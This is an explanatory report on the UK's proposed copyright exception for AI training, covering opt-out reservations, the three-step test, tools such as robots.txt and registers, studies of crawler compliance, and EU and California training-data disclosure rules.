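Szpunar treated chatbot answers separately. A chatbot that retrieves an article and uses it in an answer can infringe the publisher's right if it got around a paywall or another effective block, or if the answer recognisably reuses so much of the article's expression that the reader no longer needs the original. He thought chatbots could repeat the facts freely. He also rejected Google's argument that publishers who leave articles open to everyone have implicitly agreed to this use.

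The opinion favours developers, but it does not bind the court, and Szpunar warned that some of his views on the hypothetical questions were provisional. If the judges follow his advice, they will not decide whether Article 4 covers training. UK courts could take a judgment into account but would not have to follow it. The government based its 2024 proposal on a rule whose scope was unsettled, and much of that uncertainty remained two years later.

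### When a reservation takes effect

Questions 3 to 5 of the consultation asked whether people supported the exception, what they would change and how it would affect them. Questions 6 to 8 asked what a developer should do about a rights reservation, what should happen if it ignored one, and whether reservations should be machine-readable. Writing for the UCL Institute of Brand and Innovation Law, Alina Trapova drew on debates over the EU's exception to identify several issues that the government would have to settle, including timing.

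Suppose a developer downloads the fox from the gallery's site in January, when the page has no reservation. The gallery adds one in June. In September the developer wants to train a new model on the copy it has kept.

Many developers wanted only the opt-outs in place in January to count. OpenAI objected that if right holders could opt out at any time, every new training run would need fresh legal reviews, creating "a cycle of verification, removal, and retraining". Knowledge Rights 21, which speaks for innovation and research groups, said people would have to "relicense" content they could already access lawfully. It expected "huge overheads" that would make the UK less competitive.

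Under the right holders' approach, the illustrator's June reservation would keep her picture out of the September training run. Their argument is strongest for creators who learn about AI training only after a crawler has visited. If a reservation counts only when a developer first acquires the work, the illustrator has to opt out before she has any particular reason to, and opting out late could leave her picture in a company's training data for years.

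OpenAI's objection combines two burdens that the government could have separated. Removing newly reserved works before a training run is tedious, but with a good register, software could do much of it. Retraining a finished model every time somebody changes their mind would be far more expensive. Ministers could have made new reservations apply to future training runs but not to finished models. The illustrator's reservation in September would then have covered later training runs, and the developer would not have had to rebuild the model it had trained in the spring.

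This compromise would not have helped with models companies had already trained, because a reservation cannot undo past training. The government's outline also did not explain how the exception would treat copies developers had made before it came into force. This mattered to creators, many of whom believed that the largest companies had already taken most of what they wanted.

### Works with several owners

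Many works have more than one right holder. If the fox appeared in a picture book, the illustrator, the writer and the publisher might all have rights in the book.

Under the government's proposal, if any right holder in a work reserved their rights in an accepted format, the exception would not apply and the developer would need a licence. One owner could therefore stop the free use of a work even if the others were happy to allow it.

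Some respondents nevertheless said the position could be unclear if one collaborator opted out and the others did not, or if a work was derivative, meaning that it adapted an earlier one. The concern was reasonable, because the rule works well only if a reservation applies to the work itself and not just to one copy. Suppose the illustrator reserves her rights on her own website while the publisher puts sample pages online without a reservation. If her reservation applies only to the copy on her website, it does not clearly cover the publisher's pages, although the government had said that any owner's reservation would be enough.

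The location-based signals that developers favoured would have the same weakness. A crawler on the publisher's site would read the publisher's instructions but would not normally check for the illustrator's. A developer could therefore easily miss her opt-out, even though she would have a legal right to it.

### Who could reserve rights

The consultation document said right holders should be able to reserve their rights individually or collectively. Trapova asked whether a reservation would have to name each work or whether a body such as a collective management organisation, which licenses works for many right holders, could make a general one. For an illustrator with thousands of drawings, one instruction to such an organisation would be much easier than labelling each file. Right holders mostly wanted as many methods of reserving rights as possible, while developers wanted specific methods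 so that they would know where to look for reservations.

It is less clear whether website owners could opt out works they don't own. The gallery shows the fox but does not own the copyright, so strictly speaking it isn't a right holder and may have no authority to reserve anything. Yet the 2026 report says that blocks set up by news sites, social media platforms and web forums would count as valid opt-outs, even though platforms usually don't own their users' pictures. Officials seem to have been willing to treat a website's instruction to crawlers as a reservation, whoever owned the works on the site.

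Letting platforms opt out on behalf of their users would have been convenient for developers and would have protected many creators who never edit a robots.txt file. But it would also have given platforms, which neither made nor owned the works, a good deal of power over how the exception worked in practice. A platform could have blocked outside crawlers and then sold access to its users' posts, while an illustrator who wanted to reserve her rights might have found that the platform where she posted did not want to block crawlers.

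### The penalty for ignoring a reservation

The government's starting point was that ignoring a reservation would infringe copyright. It asked what the legal consequences should be and raised the possibility of oversight and a way to resolve disputes, perhaps outside copyright law.

Ordinary damages for infringement may not deter companies much. If the illustrator proved that a company had copied her fox picture for training, a court might award her roughly what a licence would have cost, which could be a tiny sum for one image among billions. Under section 97 of the CDPA, a court can add damages for flagrant infringement, and ignoring a clear reservation might qualify. She would still have to find out about the copying and pay for a lawsuit.

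She might not be able to stop the company from offering the model, either. If a court followed the reasoning in Getty and found that the model contained no copy of her picture, the model would not be an infringing copy, even if the developer had broken the law in training it. A company that expected this might treat damages as a business cost.

Many respondents wanted tougher action against developers who trained on works without permission, whether or not the exception was introduced. Developers' answers on timing and location suggest that they worried about infringing by accident because they had no practical way of finding a reservation. Ministers could have addressed both concerns by punishing developers who ignored an accepted signal and being more lenient with those who had checked properly and missed one. But this again required agreement on what counted as a proper check, and the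 2026 report found "little common ground" on the legal effects of a reservation.

### The three-step test

International treaties also limit the exceptions a country can create. The UK Government said it would meet its obligations under several of them, including the two that contain the three-step test. Under that test, an exception must be a special case, must not conflict with a work's normal exploitation (the usual ways of earning money from it), and must not unreasonably harm the right holder.

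The British Copyright Council, which represents right holders, argued that the exception would fail the three-step test. There is a reasonable case for that view at each step. An exception that lets anyone mine almost any kind of work for any purpose is hard to describe as a special case. Licensing works for AI training is also becoming a normal way to earn money. The Independent Publishers' Guild told the UK government that 39% of its members had already licensed content to AI companies or were discussing it. Right holders feared that they would be "competing with free" if developers could use similar works without paying. Creators who could not manage the opt-out would lose control of their work without getting anything in return. The paper *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) argues that applying the EU's data mining exception to generative AI conflicts with the test.

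Supporters of the exception can reply that the opt-out protects normal exploitation, since a publisher that wants to sell licences can reserve its rights. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on AI training and copyright, objects to general conclusions about the three-step test. It argues that critics must show, case by case, that a use causes unreasonable harm to legitimate interests, using economic analysis rather than legal opinion. That demand is fair, but it also applies to defenders of the exception, who had little economic evidence that the harm would be small.

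In his opinion on Google, Szpunar considered all three steps of the test and concluded that it "does not call for a different interpretation" of Article 4. His view is the best support for the UK plan, since option 3 followed the same model. However, it comes from the part of the opinion that he called hypothetical.

The UK government had expressed doubts about compliance with the treaties only for option 2, the broad exception with no opt-out. It seems to have thought that the right to opt out resolved those doubts for option 3. If so, whether option 3 passed the test would depend on how well people could use that right. Several right holders warned that without an easy way to opt out, option 3 would be much like option 2, and the government's doubts about option 2 would apply to it too.

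Whether a reservation binds one copy or every copy of the work also matters here. If the illustrator reserves her rights but a developer can lawfully copy the same fox illustration from the gallery's page, it is difficult to argue that the opt-out has protected her ability to sell a licence. A reservation that binds every copy would be much easier to defend under the test, but it was the version developers most wanted to avoid.

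## Could creators have reserved their rights in practice?

Option 3, the proposed opt-out exception, would have worked only if creators could tell software that a work was off limits. There were three kinds of tools for this: instructions for a whole website, signals attached to a work, and central registers of works. In December 2024 a newspaper could add a few lines of text to its own website to ask the best-known AI crawlers to stay away. An individual illustrator could do much less, especially about copies on other people's sites.

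### Instructions for a whole website

A website owner puts the robots.txt file at the top level of the site. Compliance is voluntary, but a crawler that follows the convention reads the file first, looks for rules that name it and stays out of the pages they list. The convention dates from 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, codified it in 2022.

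This file asks OpenAI's training crawler to stay out of an entire site and admits the company's search crawler:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /
```

"User-agent" introduces the crawler's name, and the slash stands for the whole site. The file does not mention Anthropic's ClaudeBot or Common Crawl's CCBot, so it allows both to copy everything. To keep them out, the owner has to add their names, and add more as companies launch new crawlers. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compiled a list of 63 AI-related names. A rule for all crawlers would be shorter, but it would also block search engines unless the owner listed them as exceptions.

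The UK Government slightly overstated the problem when it objected in the consultation document that robots.txt could not distinguish between uses, such as search and generative AI. The large AI companies now publish separate names for crawlers that collect training data, build search indexes or fetch a page at a user's request, as *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) explains. But a site owner can only allow or block a crawler by name, and has to trust the company about what happens to the copies. For example, a chatbot might fetch a page for a user, and the company might later train a model on that conversation. Separating uses is even harder with Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, because researchers, archivists and AI developers all use its copies.

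The file's rules also apply to web addresses rather than works, so a rule on the illustrator's site would not cover the gallery's copy of the fox.

### Signals attached to the work

Metadata is information stored inside a digital file, such as the photographer's name in a picture file. In principle, it can carry a rights reservation wherever the file goes. *Content ARCs* (2025), a paper on managing rights in digital works, describes how owners can refuse AI uses through the "Data Mining" field in the IPTC standard for photographs.

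The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep), which industry developed in response to the EU's opt-out rule, works for both websites and individual items. A publisher can put the signal in a file on its website, in a web page's code or inside an e-book, and can set different permissions for a page and a picture on it. RELX, a large research publisher, recommended TDMRep to the government as simple and practical, partly because it can also direct developers to licensing terms. Several broadcasters and picture platforms preferred C2PA Content Credentials, a standard for attaching a record of origin to a file. Adobe said a "do not train" tag in such a record would stay with a work wherever it appeared online.

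A tag reserving rights works only if everyone who handles the file keeps it. If an illustrator tags a picture and uploads it to a social network, the network may save a new version without the tag. People who download that version can't tell from the file that the rights were reserved. The Association of Photographers told the UK government that such metadata "is not robust, cannot be locked, and is editable at a later date". Music companies said tags are also lost when people dub a song into a video and upload it.

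Few people used these signals. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found "noai" tags, which ask AI developers not to use a page, on fewer than 0.2% of the sites it analysed. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) found that TDMRep was the main signal for no more than 1.73% of website opt-outs in each of five EU countries. Developers have little reason to look for signals that are so rarely used, which in turn gives creators little reason to add them.

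### Registers of opted-out works

A register could avoid the problem of lost tags. When a creator lists a work, the register's software can calculate a fingerprint, a compact summary of what a picture looks like or how a recording sounds. A developer then calculates fingerprints for the items in its dataset and removes any item whose fingerprint matches one on the register. The match depends on the content, so it works wherever the developer found the copy, even if someone stripped the metadata. A developer can also check works it collected years ago.

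The UK Government gave the "Do Not Train" registry run by Spawning, an AI company, as an example of a way to reserve rights. But creators often had to deal with several systems, and no law required AI firms to offer or consult any of them. An image library or collective management organisation that wanted to reserve its whole catalogue might find no easy way to do it.

For the fox, the tools compare like this:

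| Tool | On the illustrator's site | On the gallery's site | Already in a dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Works if she can edit the file and the crawler obeys | Works only if the gallery adds the rule | No effect |
| Metadata | Works if the developer reads the tag | Works only if the tag also survives the upload | Works only if the copy has a tag and the developer checks |
| Register | Works if the developer checks and finds a match | Same | Same |

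Only a register comes close to providing the broad reservation the government had suggested, which would cover every copy of a work. A register would also need the most new infrastructure, which someone would have to fund.

The BPI, which represents UK record labels, suggested making developers responsible for identifying protected works. Online platforms already use automatic content recognition to filter out infringing uploads, and the BPI said the developers of Stable Audio Open had used such tools to remove copyright music from a training dataset. This is good evidence that developers can identify protected recordings. Identifying protected drawings and photographs would probably be harder, because they have many more owners and no comparable catalogue.

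### How many websites opt out?

Researchers have counted opt-outs on different parts of the web. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti read the robots.txt files of the world's million most visited sites. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared reputable news sites with misinformation sites, using ratings from an organisation that assesses news outlets' accuracy. Mehri and colleagues randomly sampled start-ups from the directory of Y Combinator, an American investor. Lawenda examined 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany.

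| Study | Sites | When | Share opting out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | Million most visited | August–September 2025 | 10.6% fully bar GPTBot |
| Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues | 3,179 reputable news sites with a robots.txt file | 2025 | 60.0% bar at least one AI crawler |
| Mehri and colleagues | 569 start-ups | October 2026 | 3.2% bar at least one training crawler |
| Lawenda | 3.4 million sites in five EU countries | October 2026 | 0.70% (Germany) to 3.82% (Czech Republic) |

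None of these is a sample of British creators, but they show that opting out is common among news publishers and rare among ordinary sites. The share of reputable news sites barring at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025. Among the thousand most visited sites of all kinds, 25.2% barred GPTBot.

A low rate doesn't necessarily mean that people have failed to use the tools. A shop or a software company may want AI systems to know about its products. Only three of the 569 start-ups barred an AI search crawler, and 15 barred a training crawler while leaving AI search crawlers alone. (Mehri and colleagues run a company that measures visibility in AI answers, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.)

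Lawenda's results give a better reason to doubt that website owners who don't opt out have consented. He compared robots.txt files with website providers' templates. When a provider opted sites out by default, between 60% and 95% of its sites carried the opt-out, compared with at most 2.1% when owners had to turn the setting on.

The Czech figure comes mostly from one company. Between August and September 2026, Shoptet, a platform for online shops, appears to have added a line refusing AI training to its standard file. This template produced 78% of the opt-outs on the Czech list. Without it, the rate would have been 0.84% instead of 3.82%. Most of the opt-outs therefore probably reflect Shoptet's decision, not the views of individual shopkeepers.

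So whether an owner has opted out is weak evidence of whether they object to training. Option 3 would nevertheless have treated the absence of an opt-out as permission. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) makes the general point that an opt-out system means being opted in by default.

The measurements probably also miss some opt-outs. Lawenda took his lists of sites from Common Crawl, which rarely records sites that block its crawler. In a random sample of registered Slovak domains, 4.30% of the reachable sites opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list. Neither figure includes blocks made at network level, outside robots.txt.

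### What individual artists could do

The best evidence about individual creators comes from *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 203 artists. Of these, 59% had never heard of robots.txt, and over 97% wanted some way to block AI crawlers from their sites. Of the 38 who had a personal website and already knew about robots.txt, 27 had not used it, most often because they did not know how. Nine said they had no control over the file.

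The researchers recruited through artists' social and professional networks, so the sample may overrepresent artists who were worried about AI. But if those artists have never heard of the main opt-out tool, less worried ones are unlikely to know it better.

Liu and colleagues also examined 1,182 artists' websites, found through two American professional associations. More than three-quarters used one of eight hosting services. Of those services, only the paid version of Wix let artists edit robots.txt directly. Squarespace offered a switch for barring AI crawlers, and 17% of the artists on Squarespace had turned it on. Carbonmade barred two AI crawlers for everyone by default.

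Artists seem to use Squarespace's opt-out more than other people do, but five out of six artists on the platform had not turned it on. Lawenda found it turned on for under 2% of Squarespace sites in his five countries, although the two studies are about two years apart and cover different places.

Opting out may also reduce the number of visitors to a site. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, found that about three-quarters of the large news publishers they studied had blocked AI crawlers. The publishers did so at different times from mid-2023, so the researchers could compare those that had blocked with those that had not yet done so or never did. Weekly visits fell by about 7% within six weeks of blocking. Visits by a panel of human web users fell by a similar amount, though that estimate was less precise, so the fall was probably not due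 only to the loss of bot traffic.

Zhao and Berman think readers may have seen the publishers' names less often in chatbot answers. Their main sample contained only 30 newspaper publishers, and the analysis stops in May 2024, before AI summaries became a routine part of Google Search. The result is a reason for caution, but it can't be used to predict how much a publisher would lose by opting out. If it holds, a publisher that refuses AI crawlers risks losing readers it needs, so an effective opt-out would have to let publishers refuse training without disappearing from search.

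### Do crawlers obey?

Developers said robots.txt was the easiest signal for them to follow, and the evidence partly supports them. Liu and colleagues set up their own sites and watched which crawlers followed the file. The training crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta did, as did Common Crawl's, but ByteDance's Bytespider did not. Most crawlers that fetched pages for AI assistants also ignored it.

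*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger test at Duke University. The researchers recorded visits to 36 websites over 40 days and identified 130 bots by their self-declared names. On one busy site, they replaced robots.txt every two weeks with a stricter version. The last version barred all bots from the whole site except eight crawlers, mostly from search engines. They then calculated the share of each bot's requests that complied with the rules.

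Under the total ban, all requests from GPTBot, ClaudeBot and OpenAI's ChatGPT-User complied, compared with 20% from PerplexityBot, 4% from Apple's Applebot and 3% from Bytespider. Bots generally complied less as the rules became stricter. GPTBot was an exception, since only 31% of its requests complied when the file left one section of the site open, compared with all of them under the total ban.

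The two studies got different results for Applebot, which obeyed on Liu and colleagues' sites. A crawler's behaviour on one site may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Some apparent violations may come from impostors, because any bot can identify itself as GPTBot. Kim and colleagues found a few suspicious requests of this kind, but thought the university's filters might have removed others before they were counted.

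Crawlers also have to check robots.txt again after it changes. In each of the two strictest tests, 15 of 47 bots never checked the file. On other sites in the study, fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked it at least once a week. A crawler may therefore still visit an artist's site days after the artist opts out.

Neither experiment can settle the publishers' most serious complaint. The News Media Association told the UK government that some AI developers were "impersonating reputable AI bots", posing as human readers, switching network addresses and getting past tests meant to stop bots. Researchers can measure whether a crawler obeys a rule addressed to its name, but it is much harder for them to detect a crawler that gives a false name or none.

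Kim and colleagues recorded traffic from headless browsers, which load web pages without displaying them and are popular with scrapers. Only about 1% of their requests complied with the total ban, but nobody knows how many came from AI companies. The large developers may well be right that their declared crawlers mostly comply, but other software takes the same articles, as publishers say. Compliance by OpenAI does little to help a publisher sell a licence if a competitor of OpenAI can buy the text from a scraper.

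### Who should carry the burden?

In questions 8 to 11, the government asked whether reservations should be machine-readable, whether the tools needed more standardisation, how to encourage compliance and what it should do itself. Most respondents supported standardisation if the government introduced the exception, because standard tools would make opting out less confusing, but many of them opposed the exception itself.

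Creative businesses objected to the work involved in reserving their rights. A photographer would have to apply opt-out signals to old and new pictures, repeat this on several platforms and check whether developers had obeyed. A large publisher can pay someone to do this, but a self-employed illustrator would have to give up drawing time to do it.

Songs and films are also difficult because each can involve several rights with different owners, and the British Copyright Council asked how standards would deal with this. A developer could not tell from one yes-or-no field in a film's metadata which owner had refused, or what permission it still needed.

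Respondents proposed central registers and tools that would let people reserve many works at once. Some wanted ordinary statements such as "all rights reserved" to count as opt-outs, perhaps as software became better at reading them. This would spare people who had already written such a notice from having to reserve their rights again. But Lawenda estimated that fewer than 0.1% of sites in the five countries he studied had terms pages that opted out of data mining or AI training, so accepting such specific notices would have added little. General copyright notices would cover far more works, but accepting them might leave developers with much less to use under the exception.

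AI companies said they preferred robots.txt because the alternatives were less developed and less widely used. Google reported that site owners overwhelmingly said they understood robots.txt and could use it appropriately. But site owners are the people best placed to use it, so their feedback is weak evidence about how well it would work for an illustrator whose work appears on sites she doesn't run.

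The Startup Coalition, which represents young technology firms, said many of them would struggle to find the resources to follow new standards. A start-up might be able to read robots.txt but not to check every picture against several registers. This is a good argument for one common register or a free checking tool, but a weaker one for leaving the work to creators, who are often smaller than the start-ups.

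Many creative organisations wanted developers who ignored a reservation to pay damages, and wanted courts to be able to order the removal of works from datasets or models. The CDPA already prohibits circumventing effective technical protection and removing information about rights, with criminal penalties in some cases. The Alliance for IP and the British Copyright Council wanted the same protection for reservations. Robots.txt would probably have needed a new rule, because it only signals that crawlers should stay away and cannot block them.

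Most AI developers opposed writing a particular standard into law because they feared it would create unnecessary legal risk and soon be out of date. Some respondents suggested that government and industry agree a list of suitable standards and publish it as guidance. Adobe compared this to how the Financial Conduct Authority explains to firms how to comply with financial law. The Association of Illustrators worried that standardisation could create technical monopolies and raise costs for creators. Others feared that more blocking would push freely available material behind subscriptions.

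The guidance proposal seems the most workable, because officials could update a list without asking Parliament to amend the CDPA each time a format changed. But developers would need a legal duty to comply with it. Those that already obey robots.txt would follow the guidance anyway, but the scrapers that worry news publishers would have no more reason to follow it than to obey robots.txt.

Hosting services could also reduce the burden by reserving rights unless users chose otherwise. Many artists would then need to do nothing. Lawenda's figures suggest this would have far more effect than an optional switch, but Lawenda notes that the law has not settled whether a platform's default counts as the right holder's own choice. Requiring users to choose when they open an account would give better evidence of what they want, though it would not help with existing accounts.

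### How the tools have changed since 2024

Site-level tools have improved most. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, launched a service that uses its network to block AI crawlers. It can stop even crawlers that ignore robots.txt, which is only a request. The UK government describes blocking as the default, while Lawenda says Cloudflare asks the owners of new domains whether they want it.

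Network blocking works only if Cloudflare recognises the crawler, and it cannot always block one use of a site without blocking others. Google, for instance, lets sites refuse some AI uses through a label called Google-Extended, but no separate crawler uses that name. The crawler that visits is Googlebot, and blocking it would also stop it reading the site for Google Search.

Cloudflare has also introduced Content Signals, which let an owner add "ai-train=no" to robots.txt without naming each crawler. Really Simple Licensing, another addition to robots.txt, lets site owners state the terms on which developers may use their material, such as payment or acknowledgement. Both make it easier for owners to express their wishes, but neither forces anyone to comply.

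The IETF has been trying to agree a common vocabulary for stating preferences about AI use. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), a draft dated 19 August, has two categories, "train-ai" and "search". A site could allow search and refuse training in one short line. If two statements conflict, the more restrictive one applies by default under the draft.

The group has struggled to agree on even this modest vocabulary. According to IETF notes, an earlier attempt to finalise the work failed to reach consensus, and the group then removed disputed terms. The August draft still carries a warning that its contents do not reflect consensus. Its definition of search excludes AI summaries, and it has no separate category for them, so the draft does not settle how a publisher should refuse retrieval-augmented generation. It also expressly lets recipients decide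 whether to follow a preference.

The EU has done more to give opt-out signals practical effect. The European Commission (2026) told the European Parliament in July that companies signing its AI code of practice had committed to respect robots.txt, future IETF versions of it that prove workable, and other appropriate machine-readable protocols. The Commission consulted from 1 December 2025 to 23 January 2026 on which other protocols to include in a list, according to CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*. It plans to review the list at least every two years, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*.

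British creators may benefit, since large developers tend to use the same crawlers in many countries. But most of this work concerns signals on websites or in files. A register would be more useful for the fox on the gallery's page or in a dataset from 2022. In March 2026 the UK government reported that the EU was still studying whether a register was feasible.

The UK government decided that developing the tools was primarily a matter for the market. It proposed to help industry agree on best practice, encourage adoption and keep the need for regulation under review. That is a reasonable way to support tools people choose to use alongside existing copyright, but it would have been a weak basis for option 3, which could not work without them.

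## What would AI developers have had to disclose?

If the illustrator reserves her rights in the fox picture and an AI company copies it anyway, she will probably never find out. UK law does not require developers to publish what they train on, and she can learn little from the finished model's pictures, since her drawing or thousands of others could have influenced a generated fox in a raincoat.

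In the consultation document, the UK Government called greater transparency "a prerequisite" for its plan. It wrote that right holders struggle to enforce copyright when they cannot tell whether developers are using their works. It added that businesses might adopt AI tools more readily if they could judge the legal risks of the training data.

Ministers listed several things they might require of developers:

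- naming the specific works and datasets they used
- giving details of their web crawlers, such as who owns them and why they collect content
- keeping records
- providing certain information on request
- showing that they had complied with rights reservations

These measures differ greatly in scale. A developer could name its main datasets on one page, but a list of the items in LAION's largest dataset would have nearly six billion entries. Ministers did not choose between the measures. They wrote that developers might have legitimate reasons to withhold information, such as trade secrets or commercial contracts, and that small firms might need help, possibly including public funding for new disclosure tools.

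In questions 17 to 23, the government left most of the design of the disclosure duty to respondents. It asked whether developers should disclose their sources, in how much detail, and what they should reveal about crawlers. It also asked what would be proportionate, what it would cost, whether compliance needed regulation, and what respondents thought of the EU's approach. Anyone who supported option 3 as a package was therefore supporting a disclosure duty whose scope was undecided.

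### The EU's training summary

The consultation document cited two foreign laws as models. One was Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. In December 2024, EU officials were still writing the template for these summaries, so the required level of detail was still unclear.

They published it on 24 July 2025. New models have needed a summary since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market have until 2 August 2027, according to datos.gob.es (2025), a Spanish government website about open data.

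The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what a provider must disclose. The provider must name the large public datasets it used, identify its crawlers and describe how it respected opt-outs. It gives the amount of text, images, audio and video only in very broad ranges. For scraped websites, it must list the top 10% of domain names, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized firms need to list only the top 5% or the top 1,000.

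The Commission decided not to require a list of individual works, reasoning that this would go beyond a "summary". It asks for little about licensed data because the right holders are parties to those deals. Providers can describe other private datasets in general terms unless the use of those datasets is publicly known. The compulsory part does not cover material that a model only looks up while answering, as in retrieval-augmented generation.

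If a large developer scraped a million websites, it would have to name the 100,000 that supplied the most content. A national newspaper would almost certainly be among them, but the illustrator's site, with a few hundred drawings, probably would not. A large picture-sharing platform might be listed, but she still would not know whether the developer had taken her fox from there. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers answer right holders who ask about an unlisted website.

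Providers may also publish less than the template appears to require. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 2 September, is seven pages long. OpenAI disclosed that it used more than 10 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) and over a billion images, and named Common Crawl as a dataset and GPTBot as its crawler. In the field for the most relevant domain names, however, it gave only categories, such as patent repositories, document-sharing services and "region-specific portals". Asked whether it had commercial licences from right holders, it ticked "Other" instead of yes or no and explained that its partnerships may include access to archives.

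A list of categories does not seem to satisfy a requirement to list domain names. The EU's AI Office can order corrections and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It checks whether the provider has completed the summary properly, but will not investigate whether a particular book or picture was in the training data.

### California's law

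The other model was California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which took effect on 1 January 2026. The statute, section 3111 of the state's Civil Code, calls for a "high-level summary" of training datasets and lists 12 items to include, none of which mentions crawlers. The items include the datasets' sources or owners, whether they contain copyright material, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and when it collected the data.

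AB 2013 covers more companies than the EU duty. As the law firm Goodwin (2026) points out, it seems to apply to companies that materially modify someone else's model, as well as to the makers of large foundation models. A similar British rule could therefore have covered the many UK start-ups that fine-tune models built abroad.

California's disclosure requirement has produced very little detail so far. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* consists of a few paragraphs about all its systems together. OpenAI acknowledged using "data that may be protected by copyright" but named no datasets, although it identified Common Crawl in Europe. It also wrote that it began collecting data in about 2018, whereas its European summary dates the crawled data for GPT-6 Astra from about March 2013. Both dates could be right if the earlier material came from other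 people's crawls, but OpenAI does not explain the difference.

Anthropic's first disclosure was similarly general, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). The contrast between OpenAI's two documents suggests that companies disclose more when they fill in a form with specific fields than when a statute requires a summary in their own words.

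Elon Musk's company xAI challenged even this modest law in court in December 2025. It argued that training datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public" (complaint quoted in Bloomberg Law, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025), and that California was violating its right to free speech by forcing it to publish the information. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued, partly because xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026).

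The newsletter article *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that an appeal court heard the company's challenge to that refusal on 18 November and had not ruled ten days later. The duty remains in force while the court decides. AB 2013 sets no penalties, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general law against unfair competition. The trade-secret argument would carry over to Britain, but the free-speech argument would not, because it rests on the American constitution.

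### Agreement about a word

Over 90% of respondents said developers should disclose the sources of their training material. Technology companies also generally favoured more transparency, so this seemed to be among the least divisive proposals in the consultation.

But developers could describe their "sources" in very different levels of detail. OpenAI, for example, has named "publicly available data" as a source. The News Media Association told the government it wanted file names, the publisher from which each item was scraped, and digital object identifiers (permanent codes for online documents). RELX, the research publisher, supported a public list of the works, partly so that businesses using a model could judge the quality of its training material. techUK, a technology trade association, asked for "proportionate and appropriately scoped requirements" and warned about security. Developers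 mostly wanted to publish general information under industry-led arrangements.

They said that listing every work would be expensive, especially for small firms. A single web page can contain an article, a photograph and a chart with three different owners. Copyright arises without registration, so there is no official list to check. The information attached to files is often missing or wrong, and developers discard much of what they collect. The Startup Coalition accepted that software could identify some works but expected that people would have to correct the results. It said start-ups "do not have this luxury" and that new entrants would leave the market.

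Many creative organisations thought the cost of disclosure would be low, because developers must already know what they have used. One respondent wrote that it would "merely be keeping a record of what they are doing already!"

The two sides were largely discussing the cost of different tasks. A crawler needs a page's address to download it, so saving the address, date and file name adds little work. Finding out who owns everything on the page is much harder. Most of what the News Media Association requested was the simpler record-keeping, while the Startup Coalition's objection applies mainly to identifying owners. The government quoted opinions from both sides when it reported the answers on cost, but gave no figures.

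Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, said that documentation does not "create undue burdens when appropriate tools are available", and that its best-documented datasets are also the most downloaded. The second point is weak evidence, because people may take more trouble to document datasets that are already popular. Describing a dataset as a whole is also much easier than listing the works in it. Still, if volunteers and small research groups can describe their datasets, large companies should be able to do so too.

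Trade secrets are a more serious difficulty. UK Interactive Entertainment, the video games trade body, warned that disclosure could expose them or breach confidentiality agreements. The web pages are usually public, but a competitor could learn a lot from which pages a developer chose and how much of each kind it used. A full public list of works would reveal much of that selection. The European Commission dealt with this problem by not requiring providers to reveal the exact mix.

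They also disagreed about how to make developers disclose. Many creative organisations wanted a law covering any model offered in the UK, wherever the developer had trained it, and some suggested fines, damages or regular audits. Covering models trained abroad would have mattered a great deal, since the large developers train there. Others were content with codes of practice backed by penalties.

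Several AI providers favoured following the EU closely so that they could comply with one set of rules. Many creative respondents expected the EU system to be ineffective, although they commented before its template existed. OpenAI's summary suggests that their concern had some basis. A company that already publishes a summary for the EU could republish it in Britain with little extra work, but this would tell British right holders little new because they can already read the EU version.

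### Naming the crawlers

Disclosing crawlers looks much easier, because even a large company has only a handful to describe. Most major AI companies already publish some documentation about their crawlers, though no UK law requires it and the detail varies.

Right holders wanted to know who owned each crawler, what it collected content for, when it visited, how it treated rights reservations and who later received the data. Cloudflare supported requiring AI companies to state a crawler's purpose and provide contact details. In the government's technical working group on transparency, which met in late 2025, right holders' representatives put the most emphasis on disclosing purpose, so that publishers could allow search crawlers and block training crawlers.

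Published crawler names are most useful to people who run their own websites, because they can check them against their server logs, the records of who has visited. An illustrator whose pictures are on a social network usually cannot see its logs. The request for information about later recipients matters because even a site owner's logs show only the crawler that visited. If Common Crawl copied a site, the logs would not identify the AI companies that later downloaded the copy.

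A duty to identify crawlers would also help against "stealth crawling", in which a scraper hides its name to get around a block. A company that used an undeclared crawler would be breaking the rule even if no one could prove it had used the content for training. Someone would still have to trace the crawler to the company, which would be hardest for the operators with the most to hide.

### A public summary and private answers

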